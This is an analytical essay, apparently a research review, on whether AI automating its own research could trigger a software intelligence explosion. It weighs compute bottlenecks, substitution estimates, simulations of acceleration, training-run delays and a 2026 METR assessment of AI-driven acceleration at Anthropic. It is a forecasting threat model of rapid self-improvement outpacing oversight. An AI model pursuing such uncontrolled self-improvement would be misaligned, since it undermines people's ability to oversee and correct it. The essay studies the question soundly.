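K is experiment compute and L is research labour, human or AI. Both start at 1, today's level. α is the weight on compute, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. The corresponding elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ). This σ describes substitution between researchers and chips, while Tadepalli's is between research tasks. The two inputs are substitutes if ρ is above 0 and complements if it is below 0, in which case a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on output.

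If the inputs have equal weights, K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, a negative ρ makes L^ρ shrink towards zero. Output then approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so no number of AI researchers would raise output more than 32-fold.

| ρ | σ | 100 times the labour | 1 million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | no limit |
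| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 times | 109 times | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) uses this function to state the objection precisely, then argues against it. Davidson treats research output as the pace of software progress. Estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the pace to between 2 and 100 times today's. One estimate for US manufacturing is −0.4, which gives a limit of about 6 times today's pace.

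These limits may be too high, for two reasons. Duplicated work means that, with λ at 0.5, a 32-fold rise in output makes progress only 5.7 times as fast. Equal weights also probably overstate labour's contribution. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for salaries and everything else. Even if all of it had paid for research staff, compute would have made up 59 percent of the research budget. If the weights match those shares, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to about 14.

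A ceiling of 14 or 32 would still allow several years of progress in one year. It does rule out self-sustaining acceleration in almost every case, because once output stops rising, the growing difficulty of the problems takes over. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion would require:

- If σ is above 1, λ must be larger than β, which is the usual condition that r is above 1.
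- If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's share of research must be larger than β. Ho and Whitfill assumed this in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* when they cut OpenAI's r from 0.95 to about 0.3.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

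### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Their method compares changes in the price of compute relative to wages with changes in how much compute companies use per employee. Suppose chip time becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond by using ten times as much compute per employee, σ is 1. If compute per employee rises more than tenfold, companies are replacing people with compute and σ is above 1, while if it rises less than tenfold, σ is below 1.

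When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in the usual way, by the number of calculations, they got a σ of 2.58. At that value, chips and researchers are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips wouldn't stop the loop. They then assumed that useful experiments have to be close in size to the company's largest training runs, and measured compute by how many such experiments the company could run. This gave a σ of −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

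The same behaviour can give opposite answers depending on whether compute is counted in calculations or in frontier-size experiments. In a simplified example, wages stay the same, the price of chip time falls to a tenth, and training runs become 1,000 times larger. A company now uses 1,000 times as much experiment compute per employee. Counted in calculations, a tenfold fall in price led to a 1,000-fold rise in use, so σ is 3. But a frontier-size experiment now needs 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per employee despite the higher price, so by this count σ is 0.

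| Data used | σ, counting calculations | σ, counting frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as similar to their main results. That is true for the second method, but for the first, changing how they calculated compute prices moved σ below 1, which reverses the conclusion about an explosion.

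The second method has a worse problem. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-size experiments the same for every company in every year, so the estimate of σ depends entirely on changes in staff numbers. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

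There is also some evidence against the first method. If the number of calculations were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the answer, but it changed the answer completely. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings inconclusive. That seems right, because the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, and we can't determine that from the data.

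### Whether AI could get by with fewer chips

Davidson thinks estimates from other industries are a poor guide to AI research. They usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. These are good reasons to distrust a ρ of −0.4, but most of them don't show that the true value is higher. Davidson needs arguments specific to AI research to show that.

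First, experiments need less compute as software improves. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs double, so research output doubles whatever ρ is. The relevant r would then be the one for all inputs together, which for OpenAI was about 0.95 instead of 0.3, and this would remove most of the objection.

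However, it works only if experiments on models of a given ability remain useful. Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 test runs, each using 1 percent as much as its largest training run. After efficiency doubles, it can still do only 100 runs of that size, but it can do 200 if it tests ideas on models no better than the old ones. This may be enough to keep reducing the compute that existing models need, and so to enlarge the AI workforce. It is less likely to make models smarter, because some methods do little for weak models. Epoch AI suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time.

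Davidson's second argument is that researchers can learn from small runs and extrapolate. For a decade, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer frontier-size experiments. If progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed, but it hasn't. This is good evidence against the most extreme version of the objection, that extra researchers add nothing. But the worldwide total may not matter much if most progress comes from a few companies with plenty of chips. If 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on work other than final training runs, that was enough for about 900 experiments, each using 1 percent of the compute that went to the final runs.

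Small runs can also mislead. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Even reliable extrapolation might help only once. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do 1,000 times as many experiments, but that new number is then fixed. Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant multiplier doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep learning from smaller and smaller runs.

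Third, AI might choose its experiments better and stop unpromising ones early. If Karpathy's agent had known in advance which of its roughly 700 changes would help, it could have tested only those, about 20. Real agents won't have perfect foresight, but the best model in *TasteVal* already needed less than half as much compute as the experts, though nobody has measured the saving in large training runs. This saving is also limited, because even a perfect researcher has to run some experiments.

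Together, smaller experiments and better choices could plausibly make a fixed stock of chips go more than ten times as far. This gives some support to Davidson's view that a maximum speed-up below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is doubtful. From this view, Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. That estimate is a judgment based partly on conversations with AI researchers, not a measurement. But if it is right, a shortage of chips would have little effect at first. In the first table, 100 times the labour raises output 6-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 10-fold if ρ is 0. A million times the labour raises it 24-fold and 1,000-fold, respectively.

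Davidson adds that AI needs only one route to improvement that avoids large experiments, such as better tools around a model or better training data. Tools take little compute to test, but much of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain from better tools was probably due to how poor its first ones were. Data may be more promising. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks building better practice tasks for AI might be enough for an explosion, though nobody knows how far this could go without more chips.

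The two sides disagree about how much a fixed stock of chips would limit software progress, but their estimates overlap. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software progress will multiply effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Ho expects chips to be a strong bottleneck but still gives about a 15 percent chance of that much software progress in a year.

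### Methods that work best at large scale

Fixed chips could also slow the loop by limiting the largest training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied the sources of past efficiency gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate put the total gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. When they tested the main improvements on very small models, they could explain only a 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes raised this to about 76-fold.

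Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods whose savings grow with the size of the training run. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the size of training runs in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch reduced the compute needed 352-fold. They estimate that training smaller models on more text reduced it another 3.7-fold at that size, and all other changes together another 2.6-fold.

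Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360-fold, or nearly 12 doublings, and the first two changes account for more than 10 of them. The remaining 2.6-fold is only about 9 percent a year. Much of what looked like steady invention therefore came from two ideas that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, companies keep training the same kind of Transformer with increasing amounts of compute, and its efficiency grows by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM but doesn't grow when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

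If the number of chips stopped growing, this kind of growth would stop too. But a company with a large fixed stock of chips would keep the gains it already had, and if its AI researchers invented something that scaled as well as the Transformer, they could use it at full scale immediately.

They would have to recognise it first. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such methods can look modest in small experiments, and that some might even make small models worse. This strengthens the case that useful experiments have to be large. But they detected the Transformer's advantage with models of fewer than 30 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, by training models of several sizes and comparing how fast each design improved with size. If that works in general, small experiments can find methods that pay off at large scale, as Davidson hopes.

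The 352-fold figure also depends on extrapolating from small runs, and nobody has trained an LSTM at full size to check it. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap. Ho led a statistical study of past models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found almost no sign of gains that grow with scale. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because compute and software improved together over the period and their effects are hard to separate. A more important limitation is that Gundlach and colleagues' analysis stops at 2023. Ho noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data probably explains more easily than scale does.

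Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple formulas for AI capability. In the first, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms always raise capability. In the second, an extreme alternative, capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does nothing until the company gets more chips.

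They also offer the reply that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because growing compute made such methods worth looking for. A company that expected its chips to stay fixed would look for other methods, as university researchers with few chips already do to some extent.

The NanoGPT contest, with its fixed chips, is a partial test of this. Contestants made one small training run 31 times as fast in under two years, whereas Gundlach and colleagues could find less than a 100-fold gain for small models over 11 years. The comparison is uneven because the contest's total includes gains from faster code, and leaving out ideas copied from elsewhere reduces that total to about 5-fold. Even so, people who deliberately looked for gains found much more than 9 percent a year. It is unknown whether the same would happen with the largest models.

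### The experiment that would settle it

We could settle the question by measuring how much faster a company improves its largest models when its research workforce grows enormously but its stock of chips for experiments and training doesn't. If labour and chips have equal weights, ten times the labour would raise output 3.2-fold if ρ is 0 and 2.8-fold if it is −0.2, a difference too small to detect. A thousand times the labour would raise output 32-fold if ρ is 0, 10-fold if it is −0.2, 4-fold if it is −0.5 and 2-fold if it is −1, but a company could add that many researchers only if they were AIs.

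A company could give each of several groups of AI agents an identical set of chips for experiments, with 1,000 times as many agents in the largest group as in the smallest, and then train a large model using each group's discoveries. If the largest group's discoveries were far better and still worked in the large model, a fixed stock of chips wouldn't stop the loop at that scale.

If the largest group did little better, the agents might have run out of chips, or they might have already found every improvement they could, as METR's agents seem to have done in the NanoGPT contest. To tell which, the experiment would also need groups with extra chips. If those groups did better, chips were the bottleneck. The full-size training runs would make the experiment slow and very expensive.

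## Estimate how fast and how far software alone could go

Even if r is above 1 and a fixed stock of chips doesn't stop the loop, progress could still take many years to become fast, or it could become fast and soon stop as improvements run out.

### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculate how long a fully automated loop would take to reach ten times today's rate of progress. They leave out shortages of chips and data, and use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields.

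1. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40−1.01), or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last.
2. The growth rate has to double 3.32 times to rise tenfold. This takes 3.32/0.39, or about 8.5 doublings of efficiency, which they round up to nine.
3. Software improvements have recently doubled training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so the first doubling takes 4.5 months.
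4. All nine take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The weak point is the λ of 1.40, which makes no allowance for duplicated work. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.505, r is still 1.39, but reaching the tenfold pace takes 32 months. The table varies λ while holding r at 1.39.

| λ | Each doubling compared with the last | Efficiency gain before the pace is tenfold | Time |
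|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 76% as long | 500-fold | 17 months |
| 1.0 | 82% as long | 4,000-fold | 23 months |
| 0.7 | 87% as long | 130,000-fold | 32 months |
| 0.3 | 94% as long | 1 trillion-fold | 6 years |

Even a perfect estimate of r would leave the speed uncertain, because r is the ratio of λ to β, while acceleration depends on the difference between them. If both are small, each doubling adds little to the pace of research and makes the remaining problems only slightly harder, so the gain still outweighs the loss, but by a small margin.

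In the bottom row, software might well run out of improvements before progress was ten times as fast.

The calculation may be too conservative in another respect. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace of progress, but a company that automated all its research would gain an enormous workforce almost at once, so progress might jump even before the first round of self-improvement was complete.

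### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts from that jump. They imagine that AI replaces each researcher at a company with 30 systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The company gets no new chips, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. They ran the simulation many times, each time drawing four numbers at random from these ranges:

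| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to the number of researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up comes from several rough methods. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered the same 30 copies at 30 times human speed. They expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of 2 to 20, averaging 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software drives half of AI progress, so they convert the average to a factor of about 10 for software alone. But the interviewers had asked the employees to imagine that compute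 would keep growing as before, and their answers would probably have been lower with a fixed stock of chips.

In a simple economic model, software progress becomes about 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Speed helps more than numbers because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median estimate of 8 times, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements by the time research is fully automated.

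They began with the estimate of r for image recognition, 1.4. They raised it to about 4 because better software also makes models smarter, then lowered it to 1.2 because chips are fixed and improvements get harder to find. Their allowance for scarce experiments reduces r only from 4 to 3. Ho and Whitfill's correction for OpenAI would have cut the 4 by two-thirds, making the final figure about 0.5.

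The simulation gave these results:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to 60 and 20 percent and warn against taking the exact numbers seriously. For scale, about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT.

The one-year results depend mostly on the guess about the initial speed-up. Since software drives only half of AI progress, three years' worth of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. About 60 percent of the sampled initial speed-ups are above 6. Ten years' worth requires a speed-up of 20, and about 17 percent of the samples are above that. These shares almost match the simulation's results, so over a full year the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel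 out.

The feedback loop matters more for short bursts. Making three years of progress in four months requires an 18-fold speed-up. Only 21 percent of runs start that fast, but 41 percent achieve it.

Low returns to research can also offset much of a large initial speedup. If software progress starts at eight times its old pace and stays there, it brings four years' worth of AI progress in the first year. With an r of 0.5 and the median elasticity of 0.3, it brings only about 1.3 years' worth. The 60 percent figure therefore depends on the view that AI researchers can largely work around a shortage of chips.

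Davidson and Houlden also modeled AI speeding up research gradually before taking it over, which is closer to what has happened since they wrote. The chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed, at 59 percent, but the chance of ten years' progress rose to 32 percent. This version starts earlier, when software has more room to improve, so they used a higher r and more distant limits, and they attribute the rise to those changes.

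### How much room software has left

Speeding up a single piece of code soon runs into the limits of the chip, but better ways of learning could go much further. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far by comparing AI with people. They assume that training the first AI to automate all AI research takes about 10^28 calculations, while a human brain does perhaps 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain would make training 10,000 times as efficient, though they allow for this estimate being too high or too low by a factor of 100.

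They then guess how far AI could improve on human learning:

| Improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Learning from far more data than a person meets in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only what is relevant to AI research | 3 to 10 times |
| Using better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Avoiding the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the strengths of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times |
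| Using a fundamentally better learning method | 3 to 30 times |
| Letting copies share their thoughts directly | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying these gains gives a total of between 7,000-fold and 90 trillion-fold. Davidson and Houlden suspect that they counted some gains twice, so they cut the top of the range to 10 billion-fold. Including the gap between AI and people brings the total to between a million-fold and 10^16-fold. Effective training compute, which combines chips and software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this range as 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

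These numbers are little more than guesses. The largest comes from taking a rule for training language models and applying it to the brain, which may not follow it. People are also born with brains that evolution has already shaped, and AI researchers would have to find a design at least as good. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their estimated limits imply much larger gains than any on record, and mention that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion would produce more than about a tenfold gain, or roughly one year's worth of progress.

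The uncertainty matters much more for the larger claim. Three years' worth of progress needs only a 1,000-fold gain, far below the lowest limit in the simulation. Ten years' worth needs a 10-billion-fold gain, which is above the limit in 40 percent of the runs, so those runs can't reach it, however fast they go.

Progress may also slow long before software reaches its limit. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches that limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there. With the median limit of 11 years' worth of progress, acceleration would end after less than two years' worth, although progress would continue. Davidson and Houlden admit that assuming a steady fall could be badly wrong in either direction, since returns might collapse early or hold up until software is very near the limit.

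Ord adds that there may be nearer limits. A perfected neural network might still be far worse than the best possible AI, and an AI might lack the data to learn some skills. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that software progress consists partly of learning more from the same data, so the loop needs better data but not an ever larger supply. Much of today's good data comes from human experts, who can't demonstrate abilities that no person has. Forethought expects AI to make its own data by practising on tasks with checkable answers, but thinks this will slow the explosion. The problem seems smaller for AI research, where experiments supply the feedback.

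### Work that has to happen in order

In the Jones model, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Even if λ is only 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress 1,000 times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No matter how many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then do it all again.

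Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. Of those, 90 are spent on thinking that could be divided among any number of researchers, 5 on thinking that has to be done in order, and 5 on experiments that each depend on the previous result. Unlimited copies of a researcher could finish in 10 days at best. If the copies also thought 30 times as fast, the 5 days of sequential thinking would shrink to four hours and the project would take just over 5 days. Shortening it much further would require faster or fewer experiments.

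Nobody knows how much of AI research has to happen in order. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to work that people do with AI, and treats the novel part of a task as the part that can't be divided. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives examples of computations, such as simulating certain physical systems, in which each step needs the result of the one before. Training a neural network is also partly sequential, since each adjustment to the weights starts from the previous one. More chips can speed up each adjustment or allow more training runs at once, but they can't make all of one run's adjustments simultaneously.

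Trammell therefore adds a new quantity to the standard model, the capacity to divide research into useful pieces and put the results back together. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example. At any given time this capacity limits how many researchers can be useful, but research can raise the limit. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the capacity grows at least as fast as the AI workforce, the standard model's explosion goes ahead.
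- If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology the workforce is improving, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it grows only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation can make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

New copies of an AI researcher start with everything the existing ones know and can share code and results instantly, so Trammell expects a large jump in how many can work together. But that jump would happen only once, while the workforce could keep doubling. An explosion could also come from AI researchers getting smarter instead of more numerous, which this limit would affect much less.

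Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT contest, for a fixed time. METR found that a second run of the same agent doesn't double the gain, which suggests that the limit could be low for today's agents, at least without better coordination.

### Long training runs

Many improvements have no effect until a company trains a new model, which takes about three months for a leading model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, argues that retraining would slow the acceleration without preventing it. A company can use a doubling of training efficiency either to train a better model in the same time or to train an equally good one in half the time. If software would have to double five times without retraining before the pace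 of progress doubles, it has to double a sixth time with retraining, to halve the length of the training run. Acceleration then takes about 20 percent longer. If one doubling would have been enough without retraining, two are needed with it, so the delay matters most in the fastest scenarios.

This assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Davidson also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over research while training runs are still long and software progress is already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how long the modelled explosion lasts.

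| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

If the first training run takes 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining. Davidson concludes that it would be unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs had already become much shorter or AI could improve greatly without retraining.

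When Davidson and Houlden added the milder, 20 percent delay to their simulation, the results changed by no more than two percentage points. In that version, they assumed that training gets faster whenever software progress does. If training runs still took three months, only one could finish within four months. The 41 percent chance of three years' progress in four months therefore depends on much shorter runs, or on improving existing models through further training, better tools and more efficient inference. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either approach can go.

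### The time between rounds

Ord's generation time is the whole time between one improvement and the next, including training. An agent can redesign its own scaffolding in seconds, but a better pretraining method takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machinery can take decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to stall unless the slower ones keep producing improvements too.

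Shortening the rounds is also harder than it may seem. If the first round takes 12 months, the second a half of that, the third a third and so on, 100 rounds still take more than five years. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, any number of them fit into two years, but the tenth has to take only 17 hours.

Burtsev shows that extra research can't fully make up for slow cycles. Even with unlimited research effort, the effects of an improvement can't grow faster than the logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the length of a cycle. If the reproduction number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effects double every six months at best. If the number is 1.2, they double every two years or so at best. Cutting the cycle to one month would make growth up to six times as fast in both cases.

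Long rounds don't necessarily make an explosion safer. At the tenfold pace Chan and colleagues calculate, efficiency doubles about every two weeks, so if a company still needed three months to train a model, efficiency would grow roughly 100-fold between the start of one training run and the start of the next. Ord warns that larger jumps between models would give society less chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful AI before far more powerful systems arrived. He suggests governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

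## Look for acceleration in current data

AI now does a large part of the work at the companies that build it. If it can drive its own progress, those companies should already be improving their models faster than before. Most of the evidence is private, but in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November, METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked on the assessment for over eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

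METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. It used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and included models the company hadn't released. It dated the unreleased models by the day most employees got access to them, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
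| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

The 95 percent interval makes the main result look more certain than it is. Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and that most of the other analyses fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger. Not everyone on METR's team agreed with the conclusion.

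METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks other factors mattered a lot in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. Another said people now try far more of the experiments that take a day or two to set up, which they used to skip. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

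Outsiders can't check most of METR's case, which rests on more than the benchmark scores. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

The gap between private and public information had already mattered in August. Anthropic's public risk report said the speed-up from AI was "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version said the company had plausibly passed that point, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

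A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated once it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it already has. I'm less sure, because METR compared the current pace with a 19-month trend that included the slow stretch, and the fastest sustained rate may have been higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

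### A jump or a faster trend

One unusually good model could also make the later trend look steeper. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, apparently a larger kind of model than its earlier Opus models. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Mythos might have scored so well because Anthropic used more training compute than usual, in which case the faster pace might not last. It adds that Anthropic may tune its models to its internal benchmarks. METR's finding about compute counts against the compute explanation but not against the possibility of tuning.

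The unreleased models are the best evidence for a lasting change in the rate of progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in that rate. The later internal models rule that out. But in *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. This seems to me at least as plausible as a clean doubling.

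Broader data also show some acceleration, but don't link it to AI's contribution to research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four, including the ECI and METR's time horizons, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Reasoning models seem to have caused it, and a new training method can speed up progress whether or not AI helped to find it.

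Industry totals can also mislead. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share rises, growth in the total speeds up even if neither company's growth does. Growth in an average of several companies' capabilities could speed up for the same reason.

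The latest time horizons are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly software tasks, now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If the trend continues, their time horizons will pass a 40-hour working week in about two months and a working month in under ten months.

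Doubling every 3.6 months is only about 20 percent faster than doubling every 131 days, the figure Tadepalli used for the period since 2023, and the tasks have changed in the meantime. A steady doubling time isn't acceleration, however short it is. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people whom METR tests on coding and optimisation, so future changes in pace will be harder to detect.

### Code and research done by AI

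Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By the third quarter, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

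Lines of code are a poor measure of research. Code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, but nothing in METR's assessment suggests that progress sped up by a similar amount. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure is almost certainly an overstatement, because it measures quantity, not quality. AI can write long programs where short ones would do, or tests and tools that nobody would have paid a person to write. METR's *Notes* include a finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automated tests in one popular benchmark.

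The value of the extra code depends on how well it can substitute for other scarce work, such as deciding what to test. Suppose code has a weight of one third in a researcher's output and all other work has the remaining two thirds.

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | 8 times the code | 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times the output | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 1.48 times |

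In the bottom row, going from 8 to 45 times the code raises output by only 5 percent. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual Anthropic researcher can do. That is possible, but confirming it from the code figures would require a separate estimate of how useful the code is.

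Anthropic has also tried to measure research directly, and estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. This measure is closer to what matters for a self-improvement loop, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. If companies automate the easiest work first, the last quarter of the research will take longer to automate than the first quarter did.

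OpenAI says the share of research compute used by its internal coding systems grew 100-fold in six months, a figure that is even harder to interpret. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent, but it might have risen from 0.3 to 30 percent or from 0.01 to 1 percent.

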